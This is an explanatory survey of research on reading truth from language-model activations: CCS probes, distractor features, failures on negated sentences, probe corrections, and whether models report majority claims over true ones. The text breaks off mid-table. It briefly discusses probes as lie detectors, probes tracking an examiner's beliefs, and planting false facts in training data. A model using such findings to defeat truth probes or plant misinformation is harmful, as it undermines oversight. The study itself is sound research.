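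In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that a CCS probe's outputs are not the model's own probabilities. Outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 for a statement and its negation always have a lower loss than 0.6 and 0.4, however uncertain the model is, so training pushes every output towards 0 or 1. At best, the probe shows whether the model judges a statement true or false, not how confident it is.

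The last two rows have the same loss but opposite answers, so the loss can't be used to distinguish a probe that is always right from one that is always wrong. Burns and colleagues scored each probe's answers both as given and reversed, and kept the better result, so its accuracy could never be below 50%. They suggest using conjunction checks to choose between the two without labels, since these checks can expose a judge that reverses every verdict.

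The tests of CCS covered six models of the time and ten sets of questions, on matters such as film reviews, news topics and story endings. Averaged over five models, leaving out one that had been trained on most of the question sets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own outputs and 83.7% for a probe trained with the correct answers. Its accuracy also varied with the wording of the prompt about half as much as that of the models' own outputs. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on the other tasks, so it hadn't simply learned which answer was more common in one set of questions.

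In one experiment, a probe stayed accurate when a change to the prompt made the model's output less accurate. Burns and colleagues put several wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The unfamiliar prompt, rather than imitation of false answers, may have caused the model's drop, because models behaved in much the same way when the questions at the start had correct answers. The probe's accuracy also depended on where it read the activations, and fell from 81.0% to 73.5% in the part of the network that produces the output.

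### Any yes-or-no feature can pass

CCS relies on the idea that few features inside a model, apart from truth, satisfy the negation rule. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the rule perfectly.

A probe can have the lowest possible loss while tracking only an arbitrary feature, such as whether a question has an odd number of letters. If h is 1 for questions that do and 0 for those that don't, such a probe could output h for the "Yes" version and 1 − h for the "No" version. The consistency term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because either h or 1 − h is 0. This probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions with an odd number of letters, so it answers "no" to "Are cats mammals?", which has 14.

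There are 2^n such features for n questions, one for each way of answering them all. The same number of truth assignments pass every negation check on n unrelated claims.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for imperfect probes, after correcting a flaw in the loss's confidence term, which favoured low outputs. Under the original loss, a probe that must give every statement the same number does best with 0.4, although 0.5 would be the natural choice for a probe without information. Under the corrected loss, an examiner could reverse any selection of a probe's answers without changing the loss, by subtracting both outputs for each question from 1. For example, outputs of 0.8 and 0.3 become 0.2 and 0.7. Each pair has a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, and the two pairs are equally confident.

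These proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. A CCS probe can use only a weighted sum of the activations, and many features may not be readable in that way. The feature it finds depends on the prompt, the random starting weights and what is prominent in the activations, and the loss itself gives no reason to expect that feature to be truth.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the probes by adding distracting features to the text. In their main test, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, processed each film review twice, once followed by "positive" and once by "negative". They then added a random word to the end of both versions, "Banana" for half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The probes classified the reviews with high accuracy without the added words, but adding them reduced accuracy to 50%, which is chance level. Many of the CCS probes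 instead predicted the added word with 100% accuracy. Others didn't, although the CCS probes differed only in their starting weights.

Real reviews don't end in "Banana" or "Shed", so Farquhar and colleagues next tested a more natural distraction. They added to each prompt the randomly chosen opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive". The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. The probes may have been detecting only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the results fit both explanations. A model with additional training to follow instructions was more resistant, and the effect was as clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

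In a third test, the prompt described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about texts on companies, but it never gave her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes misclassified company texts, as Alice would, but classified other texts well. Two other unsupervised methods remained accurate.

Ordinary changes to the prompt also affected the results. On questions designed to draw out common misconceptions, Chinchilla's probes did better when the prompt included an instruction to take each question literally and avoid myths. Without labels, an examiner has no principled way to know which prompt is best. A probe trained on the correct answers worked well in all these experiments, so the activations contained the right information, but the negation rule didn't identify it.

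### How a "Banana" probe can be consistent

In an online discussion, a reader objected that the result with the random words shouldn't be possible. Both versions of a question end in the same added word, so a probe that detects "Banana" gives them the same output. If both outputs are 1, the loss is 2, its maximum.

A reply on behalf of the team explained that the probe detects a combination of two words:

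| End of the prompt | Probe's output |
|---|---|
| positive, Banana | 1 |
| negative, Banana | 0 |
| positive, Shed | 0 |
| negative, Shed | 1 |

The two outputs for each review add up to 1, and the final answer is "positive" for every review with "Banana". This is the probe from the proof, with "Banana" as the feature h.

Normalisation didn't prevent this, even though it removes the difference between "positive" and "negative" endings. Let a be 1 if the ending is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative", and let b be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The probe detects the product ab. Among the prompts that end in "positive", a is always 1, so subtracting the average removes it. But ab is 1 for half of these prompts and −1 for the other half, so its average is 0 and subtracting it changes nothing.

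Stronger normalisation wouldn't solve the problem, because the probe that CCS should find has the same form. It combines whether the review is positive with whether the prompt ends in "positive", so a procedure that removed every such combination would also remove the information about truth.

A weighted sum can detect ab only if the model represents this combination along its own direction, and whether it does remains uncertain. According to the reply, the team had seen this in unpublished plots but didn't expect it in every case. The reader thought the pattern would be shocking if it were general, because ordinary probes would then often fail when an irrelevant feature changed, and they typically don't.

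### The contrast pairs do most of the work

Burns and colleagues also tried a method without a consistency term. For each pair, they subtracted one version's normalised activations from the other's, then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. The method was right 70.1% of the time, about one percentage point less than CCS.

Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and CCS gave the same answers more often than two unrelated methods of equal accuracy would. On Chinchilla, PCA was often at least as accurate as CCS, and its results varied less from run to run. Most of CCS's success therefore seems to come from building contrast pairs rather than from its loss.

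The negation rule still plays a part, because the pairs build it into PCA. Suppose a direction gives the two versions of a question the scores x and y. PCA looks for a direction where the average of

(x − y)² = x² + y² − 2xy

is large. This happens when both scores are far from zero and have opposite signs. Scores of 1 and −1 give 4, whereas scores of 1 and 1 give 0. PCA therefore favours confident and opposite scores without an explicit rule. It also has the same weakness, since it found "Banana" and "Shed" as readily as CCS did.

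### Probes that fail on "not"

If people can label some statements as true or false, a probe can learn from the labels directly. Azaria and Mitchell did this in 2023 with statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. Their probes were fairly accurate even on subjects left out of the training data, but almost none of the statements contained a negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta, and added negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers. About half of the negated sentences were true, so guessing would give about 50% accuracy.

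| Subject | Affirmative sentences | Negated sentences, none in training | Negated sentences, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

The extra training data included the affirmative versions of the test sentences and negated sentences on the other subject, neither of which should be necessary to train a probe that detects truth.

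CCS failed in a different way. Levinstein and Herrmann gave it pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". It achieved a very low loss, but its accuracy was between 50% and 57%. At one layer, the probe's average output was 0.990 for sentences without a negation and 0.012 for sentences with one. It had learned to detect negation, so it called almost every affirmative sentence true and almost every negated sentence false. Such a probe can be fully consistent without distinguishing true sentences from false ones. Normalisation was meant to prevent this, but subtracting averages removes only a difference in averages. The probes in these results had an extra layer of their own, which lets a probe respond to other kinds of difference.

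The accuracy of 37% on negated facts is worse than guessing, so the probes had found something related to truth, but it often pointed the wrong way for negated sentences. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed an explanation in 2024. In the models they examined, true and false statements separate along two directions. One is a general truth direction, which works the same way for all statements. The other depends on polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated), with true affirmative statements towards one end and true negated statements towards the other.

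Suppose, for illustration, that the second signal is twice as strong as the first. The positions might then be:

| Statement | General direction | Polarity-dependent direction |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1 | 2 |
| False, affirmative | −1 | −2 |
| True, negated | 1 | −2 |
| False, negated | −1 | 2 |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can use both signals, for example with weights of 1 and 2. A true affirmative statement then scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so the probe correctly classifies it as true. A true negated statement scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe wrongly classifies it as false. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can give the second signal a weight of 0 and correctly classify true and false statements of both kinds.

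Bürger and colleagues train their own probe on both kinds. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure, which fits one direction to truth labels and another to polarity labels, then combines a statement's positions along both into a single probability. The direction fitted to polarity separates affirmative from negated sentences whether or not they are true, so it is not the polarity-dependent truth direction in the table. Bürger and colleagues report 94% accuracy on simple statements. In written scenarios where a model lies, their probe detected 95% of cases correctly, compared with 73% for CCS. The general direction could still be a mixture of other features, since nobody can test every change in the statements.

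### Stronger models represent negation more uniformly

The failure on negated sentences also depends on the model. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about a topic and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. They did this for six topics and eight Llama models.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
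|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, with and without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, with and without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with and without instruction training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures came from the models and not from the probes. Four different kinds of probe gave almost the same results on the more capable models. The probes also weren't creating the pattern themselves, since on one topic they separated true from false statements perfectly in Llama 3.1 8B but did little better than chance when the model's weights were random.

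The progress is less decisive than the table suggests. Bao and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a true statement above a false one, was higher than 0.5, so a barely useful probe with an AUROC of 0.55 counts the same as an excellent one. All eight models also come from one family. The results fit the explanation by Bürger and colleagues if the general truth direction becomes stronger relative to the polarity-dependent one as models improve, but the transfer test doesn't measure that.

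Probes for Llama 3.1 8B that were trained on single statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". On three topics they did noticeably better with "and".

### Negating the question

An examiner can also negate the question instead of the claim. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions and then asked them either "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" Using labelled answers, they trained a probe on the model's activations just before it replied to the first question. The probe's AUROC was 0.815 for that question but fell to 0.650 for the negated one.

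At that point in the process, the activations contain both the model's judgement and the reply it is about to give. A model that judges an answer to be right should reply "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and a probe can confuse the judgement with the reply. Jang and colleagues separated them in three steps:

1. Give the model the same answer to judge under two different instructions, and subtract one set of activations from the other. The answer hasn't changed, so the difference comes from the instruction.
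2. Find the directions that recur in these differences across many answers. There were typically about eight.
3. Remove these directions from the probe. If w stands for its weights and the columns of E are the directions, the new weights are (I − EEᵀ)w.

Suppose the activations have two parts, a judgement that is 1 under both questions and a reply signal that is 2 under the first question and −2 under the negated one. A probe with weights of 3 and 2 scores 3 + 4 = 7 on the first question and 3 − 4 = −1 on the negated one, so its verdict changes. Removing the reply direction reduces the second weight to 0, and the probe then scores 3 on both.

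With this correction, the AUROC for the negated question rose from 0.650 to 0.802, close to the 0.805 for a probe fitted directly to that question. It rose from 0.504 to 0.827 when the models judged whether one statement follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 when they judged whether a response was safe. In each case, step 1 had used negated questions only from other tasks.

Steps 1 to 3 need no labels, but the original probe does, so the method cannot discover truth from consistency alone. The corrected probe's agreement with itself across instructions is weak evidence of reliability, because the correction removes whatever changes with the instruction. Its scores also match the labels, which is stronger evidence.

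Jang and colleagues also fitted the probe to each model's own replies to the ordinary question, instead of to the labels. When a model's replies to the ordinary and negated questions contradicted each other, the corrected probe still predicted the ordinary reply from the activations under the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.953. In many of these cases, the model's judgement seems to have stayed the same while its reply used the wrong word.

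Results from earlier layers support this reading. Halfway through the network, the original probe worked almost equally well for both questions, with AUROCs of 0.786 and 0.783. Nine tenths of the way through, the AUROCs were 0.813 and 0.632. A contradiction in the written answers can therefore arise late, after the model has formed a usable judgement. The models tested were open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that gave short replies without reasoning at length, so the largest current models may behave differently.

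### Four standards for a belief

A probe's output is a number that correlates with truth on some set of statements. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether it reads something like a belief. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it should be mostly right about matters where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise it couldn't help to explain why the model performs well.
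- Coherence: it should obey logic and probability, give the same result for different wordings of a claim, and work for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it should work for different subjects, such as cities, numbers and plants.
- Use: the model should rely on it when producing its output.

CCS relies only on part of the coherence standard. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that this part can't distinguish truth from a property such as "believed by most Westerners". On a settled question, most Westerners accept a claim and reject its negation, so a probe that tracks their opinion passes the negation check. It still passes when most of them are mistaken and its answer is therefore wrong.

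More demanding checks would rule out some of these properties. If 60 out of 100 people believe p and 60 believe q, as few as 20 may believe both. In that case the majority accepts each part but rejects "p and q", so a probe that tracks majority opinion would fail a conjunction check. But no logical check can detect a probe that tracks the beliefs of one perfectly consistent person, or the facts of an imaginary world. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent the beliefs of many people and groups, because doing so helps the models predict what those people write. A probe could mistakenly find one of these representations, such as the model's representation of what its human examiner believes.

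High accuracy doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because people can label only claims they have settled. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude claims such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from any usable test. For the remaining claims, truth largely coincides with scientific consensus and with what anyone can verify online, so a probe that tracks consensus would score nearly the same as one that tracks truth. Distinguishing the two requires test statements about which the popular belief is wrong.

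If the same direction represented truth in every subject, an examiner could use labelled claims about cities to anchor a probe that judged claims about economics. The evidence for this uniformity is mixed. Herrmann and Levinstein cite a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark in which the best direction differed even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that this problem shrinks in more capable models, at least for negation.

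### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can extract information that plays no part in the model's decisions. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster does very well by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle does not believe the reversed predictions and still buys shares according to the original ones.

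Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by changing the model's activations along that direction and observing the effect. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) did this with pairs of related statements in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. In one pair, the premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere and has winter in December contradicts the hypothesis that its shortest period of daylight is in June.

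They first measured how the premises affected the probes. For one probe on Llama 2 7B, the average probability of a hypothesis was 0.50 without any premise, 0.92 after a premise that supported it and 0.10 after one that contradicted it. A probe that reads beliefs should show this pattern. But when a probe had been trained on statements without premises, an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters often changed its output about as much as a relevant premise did. Including premises in the training roughly halved this effect. Context may therefore also cause false contradictions when an examiner reads judgements from activations.

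Schouten and colleagues then moved the activations of the premise towards "false" in seven layers of Llama 2 13B, without changing the text. This lowered the probability of hypotheses that followed from the premise and raised the probability of those that contradicted it, by at most about ten percentage points. The direction therefore carries some of the influence of one statement on another, though probably not all of it. They used the same direction to move the activations and to measure the effect, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's written answers would change too.

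Jang and colleagues found that moving the activations one unit along their original probe's direction multiplied the odds of the reply meaning "correct" by about 11 when the model had to answer "yes" or "no", by about 3.7 when "A" meant correct and "B" incorrect, and by 1.6 when the letters were swapped. Random directions and directions fitted to shuffled labels had almost no effect. Because the effect persisted when the letters were swapped, the direction can't just be making a particular word more likely.

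These interventions are good evidence that models use something the probes detect, but that could be a representation of what people commonly believe. If a model based its verdicts on common belief, moving its activations along that direction would change its verdicts in the same way.

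## Could a consistent model be reporting what is said most often?

A probe that tracks majority opinion can pass every negation check, and so can a model whose own verdicts follow the majority of its training text. The frequency of a claim in training text clearly affects what language models recall, but it is less clear how often frequency determines their verdicts when the popular answer is false.

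### Familiar words and popular claims

A model that judged statements by how familiar their words are would tend to accept both "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is not the capital of Australia", because the two consist of almost the same familiar words. It might also reject both a claim about an obscure town and its negation. Negation checks would detect both kinds of inconsistency.

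A majority judge instead goes by claim frequency, which is how often the training data asserts a claim in any wording. Suppose more texts name Sydney as Australia's capital than Canberra or Melbourne. The judge accepts "Sydney is the capital of Australia". It reverses its verdict when a claim contains "not", so it rejects "Sydney is not the capital of Australia". It passes the check, but both answers are wrong.

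Suppose an examiner tests both judges on 1,000 claims and their negations. Most texts are right about 900 of the claims. The other 100 are popular falsehoods, which appear in texts more often than their true negations. The familiarity judge accepts every claim and every negation, because all the words are familiar.

| | Familiarity judge | Majority judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with opposite verdicts | 0% | 100% |
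| Accuracy on all claims and negations | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy on the popular falsehoods and their negations | 50% | 0% |

The majority judge performs very well overall but fails on exactly the claims that most need checking. Whenever it is wrong about a claim, it is also wrong about the claim's negation, so passing the consistency check leaves the chance that its answer is right at 90%. Testing it on uncontroversial claims with known answers wouldn't reveal the problem either, just as such a test can't distinguish a probe for consensus from a probe for truth.

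Checks that link several claims can sometimes expose a model that reports what is said most often. Mercury takes about 88 Earth days to circle the Sun, and about 176 pass between one sunrise and the next, so its day is longer than its year. Most people would guess the opposite. A model that judges both figures true, because astronomy pages repeat them, but judges it false that Mercury's day is longer than its year has contradicted itself. This check works only if the majority is right about the claims linked to its mistake and the examiner thinks to link them.

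### Frequency and recall

Models recall a fact more reliably if it appears often in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM-176B, a large open model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents mentioned both, and more than 55% when 10,000 did. Questions about rarely mentioned facts don't seem to be inherently harder, since people who could read the relevant text did best on them.

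To test whether frequency was the cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions. The second model did much worse on questions for which they had removed many documents.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later found that this relation is strong but has limits. The study tested OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability that the model recalled it was 0.93. The study also used a frequency threshold alone to predict which facts the model would recall. In English, the best threshold was 108 documents, and its predictions were right 82% of the time. Predicting that the model would recall every English fact would have been right about 80%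 of the time. About 200 of the threshold's wrong predictions were facts above it that the model got wrong, and only 7 were rarer facts that the model knew.

Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Across the 16 models in the main analysis, a model's size and the number of scholarly works on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in the quality of the references.

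None of these studies counted how often texts assert a claim. Kandpal and colleagues and Liu and colleagues counted documents in which two names occur together, so a page explaining why Sydney is not the capital of Australia would add to Sydney's count. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of their counted documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. Better recall of frequent facts also doesn't show that a model repeats the majority's claim when it is false, because the majority is right about most facts in such tests.

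### Popular wrong answers

A model's mistakes are better evidence of whether it reports what is said most often. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of a person or city by how many languages had a Wikipedia page about it. Roughly 40% to 70% of the wrong answers were more popular than the right ones.

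The effect depended on the topic. When GPT-3.5 got a birthplace wrong, the median city it named had pages in 186 languages, compared with 75 for the right city. For films, the wrong directors were less popular than the right ones, with medians of 5 and 21 languages. For films and songs, most models were more confident in a wrong answer if Wikipedia articles often mentioned it with the subject of the question. This tendency was no weaker in the larger Qwen2.5 models than in the smaller ones.

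These mistakes are not necessarily popular falsehoods. When a model has no information about where a player was born, a well-known city is a sensible guess, even if nobody has ever claimed the player was born there.

Differences in frequency can cause errors even when every statement in the training data is true. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial sentences in which one pattern was 2 to 100 times as common as a similar one. The models tended to complete the rare pattern with the common pattern's ending. Each doubling of the ratio added about the same amount to the error rate, and larger models made the error more often.

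### Frequency and verdicts

Some older models behaved partly like the familiarity judge. In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) studied 32 BERT-type models, which fill in a missing word. They used sentences such as "Paris is the capital of ___" and versions with a different meaning, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". For each subject, they compared the two answers that appear with it most often in the training text.

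If an answer was the one most often mentioned with the subject in the training text, that raised the chance that BERT-base would choose it by 18.5 percentage points. The presence of the exact sentence in the training text raised the chance by only about 3 points. BERT-base therefore relied partly on which names appear together, regardless of what the sentence claimed about them. These estimates depend on the unverifiable assumption that Elazar and colleagues accounted for everything else that affects both the training text and the predictions.

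Later models had a related problem when judging whether one statement follows from another. In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B on pairs of statements in which the premise had been replaced with an unrelated one. For example, "George Bush resided in Texas" does not imply that he is a politician from Texas. The models were about twice as likely to accept such an inference if they had separately judged the conclusion to be true. A model with this bias can pass an entailment check without drawing any inference if it already accepts the conclusion.

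McKenna and colleagues call these conclusions "attested", meaning that the training data probably contains them. But they identified attested conclusions by asking the models, not by searching the data, so the result shows the influence of what a model already accepts, which may or may not come from frequency. In another experiment, they replaced names with placeholders such as "location X" and measured frequency more directly, using word counts from Google's collection of books. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a bad inference if the conclusion's wording was more common than the premise's.

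This bias often leads to the right answer because general words are usually more common than specific ones. Sprinting entails running, for example, and "run" is more common than "sprint". *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (Cheng, Wang and Steedman, 2025) found that models still had this bias and that training them on inference problems strengthened it.

Other recent results are mixed. *MemoReason* (2026) measured how much OLMo-3-7B-Think's accuracy on questions about a document falls when fictitious names replace the real ones. The drop was not clearly related to how often the real names appear in the training data (the correlation was −0.10, with an interval that includes zero). Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, repeated statements in a simulated news feed. Repetition made Gemma 3 4B rate the statements as more true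 but had no such effect on GPT-5-nano.

Repeating a falsehood in the training data has a much stronger effect. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching truthful ones. At a dose of 1,000, all eight models gave the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time when asked directly. But when the models had to use the same fact to choose a card in a game, the planted answer's share of choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. So a model can repeat a planted falsehood almost every time it is asked but rely on it less elsewhere.

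### What sounds true and what is true

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, come closer to testing whether models prefer popular falsehoods. They used OLMo3 and Apertus, whose developers have released the training data and many versions saved during training. Each prompt began with obvious statements labelled true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. The model then had to judge either a surprising truth, such as the one about Mercury's day, or a common misconception, such as "frogs are reptiles", so a model that goes by what sounds true does badly on both.

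Performance repeatedly rose and fell between versions of the same model, although scores on ordinary tests were stable. Training therefore didn't steadily move the models from what sounds true towards what is true. In a similar test with sums, where the example answers happened to form an upward count, OLMo3-32B went from 81% correct to 0% and back to about 82% within 40 billion tokens of training. Larger models followed misleading patterns less often, but their performance still dropped suddenly in the same way on harder tasks.

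However, the labelled examples fit both "is true" and "sounds true". The same ambiguity affected CCS probes when "Banana" fitted the consistency rule as well as truth did. The model may therefore score low because it inferred the wrong rule from the examples, even if it has stored the right fact about frogs. Wen and colleagues also didn't count how often each claim is asserted in the training data, and a claim can sound true without being common.

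### One false rule or many random errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, removed the difference in frequency. The main experiment used 5,000 maths problems, each appearing in the training data once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other, they followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

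Measuring which solution a model prefers is harder than it looks. Suppose that a problem has 12 possible wrong answers and the training data contains one of them, chosen at random. A model that simply reproduces the frequencies, without knowing which error was chosen, gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer about 4%. Compared with any one wrong answer, the correct answer seems to win by 12 to 1, but the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore adds up the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the error generator can produce:

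share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong answers)].

A model that only reproduces the frequencies scores 50%, however many forms the error can take.

| Model size (parameters) | Share against random errors | Share against one false rule | One false rule, answers of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 48.1% |
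| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 49.3% |

The largest of these models favoured the correct answer by 9 points more than frequency alone would explain when the competing answers were random errors, but no model favoured it when they followed a single false rule.

The figures below 50% don't show a preference for falsehood, because the false rules produced answers that were on average 0.58 characters shorter than the correct ones. Shorter strings tend to get more probability, since the model multiplies fewer probabilities together. The last column includes only problems whose answers had the same length, which removes most of this effect.

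The low shares against random errors arise instead because small models give a lot of probability to wrong answers that never occur in their training data. In a related test with no false solutions in the training data, the correct answer's share was 99.7% for the 86-million-parameter model but only 64.1% for the smallest. A small model could therefore have a slight preference for truth that this measure would miss. On a second set of maths problems, the preference for truth over random errors appeared from 12 million parameters and reached 59.4% at 86 million.

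One false rule did less well than the truth. It added a fixed number to the result of the first multiplication and left the rest of the calculation correct. Against this rule, the correct answer got a share of 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest, although the lengths matched and there was only one wrong answer. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this. In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models favour whichever set of answers they can store more compactly, but withdrew the claim after further experiments failed to support it.

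How predictable the errors are seems to matter more. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against a single false rule. It fell to between 43.1% and 44.7% when a digit in the problem determined which wrong answer the training data contained. Even then, the 474-million-parameter model gave the correct answer a higher probability than that wrong answer, at 65.1% of their combined probability. The low overall share may partly reflect greater uncertainty in the models' arithmetic.

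Giving the false rule a majority had a large effect. Models preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed that rule, and in 90% when 80% did.

Popular misconceptions are more like the false rule than like random errors. If 40 people misremember a date in 40 different ways, the correct date stands out, but not if they all copy the same wrong date. The experiment suggests that predicting text may help a model reject scattered mistakes but does little to help it reject a shared one.

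How far this applies to large commercial models is uncertain, and Krestnikov makes no claims about them. The models in the main experiments were trained only on maths problems, whereas a false rule of arithmetic in ordinary training data would conflict with a huge number of other texts. Krestnikov also tried Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names consistently so that "France" always became "Japan". Models with up to 86 million parameters preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they didn't favour the truth over this systematic falsehood either.

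### How training could favour truth over frequency

Training data contains clues to truth besides how often it asserts a claim. A text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat. A model that represents the first claim as false can therefore predict the second one better. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn to represent truth because it improves such predictions. They call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

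The supporting evidence comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. They labelled 2.09% of the mentions false. If these were scattered at random, both mentions in a pair from the same article would be false about 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, so when one mention is false, the chance that another in the same article is false rises from about 2% to about 4%. The share of false mentions also varied 23% more between articles than chance would explain.

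These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because an event is labelled "false" when the article presents it as not having happened. The sentence "The talks did not take place" contains such an event but may be true. The figures therefore show that denied events cluster in the same articles, not that false claims do.

Ravfogel and colleagues also showed how a truth signal could arise in a very simple model. Each training text pairs two subjects with attributes, such as France's capital with Paris and Churchill's nationality with British. Either both attributes are correct or both are random. A model that can detect whether the first attribute is correct can predict whether the second will be too. If half the texts are correct and there are many possible attributes, this reduces uncertainty about the second attribute by one bit. If 99% are correct, the reduction is only about 0.08 bits.

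The simple model learns to do this in several steps:

1. It memorises the usual attribute of each subject.
2. When it reads a subject and an attribute, it combines signals from both. If they match, the signals partly cancel and leave a smaller total.
3. A standard operation called normalisation rescales the activations to a fixed size. After a match, it enlarges what remains, so the model becomes more confident about the next attribute.

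After normalisation, a probe can separate true from false texts. In a version trained on 99% correct texts, the model memorised the attributes within 1,000 training batches, but the truth signal appeared only after about 7,500.

Llama 3 8B, a much larger model, reacted to context as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Moving the model's activations towards "true" tended to raise it again. This suggests that the truth direction played some part in the drop, though the model may also have been continuing a pattern of wrong answers.

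This signal reflects more than familiarity with the words, because it depends on whether the subject and attribute belong together. But in the simple model, the "true" attribute is by design the one that appears most often with the subject. The experiment therefore shows how a model could become good at identifying what most texts say, but not how it could learn that most texts are wrong.

Clustering could in principle also help a model reject a false claim that is more common than the true one. Suppose that 600 pages give Sydney as Australia's capital and 400 give Canberra, but the 600 pages also contain many other mistakes that the rest of the training data contradicts. A model that has learned that errors cluster could give those pages less weight and answer Canberra. Ravfogel and colleagues didn't test such a case, since no false attribute in their data was more common than the true one.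 Clustering also wouldn't help with a misconception that otherwise accurate pages repeat, because the accurate claims around it would make it look true.

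## How can truth be separated from frequency in an experiment?

An experiment can separate truth from frequency only if it includes enough claims that are false but widely repeated, or true but widely denied. Ordinary test sets contain few of these, so a model that goes by what most text says scores almost as well as one that goes by what is true.

True statements also tend to have a higher likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to their exact words. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) measured this for LLaMA-2-70B. The correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and 0.95 for statements about the meaning of Spanish words. A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore appear to detect truth very well on either set.

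### Four kinds of claim

An experiment can separate truth from frequency by using claims for which the two vary independently. In the table below, a claim is "often asserted" if the training data contains more assertions of it than contradictions, and "rarely asserted" if it contains fewer. Suppose again that more texts name Sydney than Canberra as Australia's capital.

| | Often asserted | Rarely asserted |
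|---|---|---|
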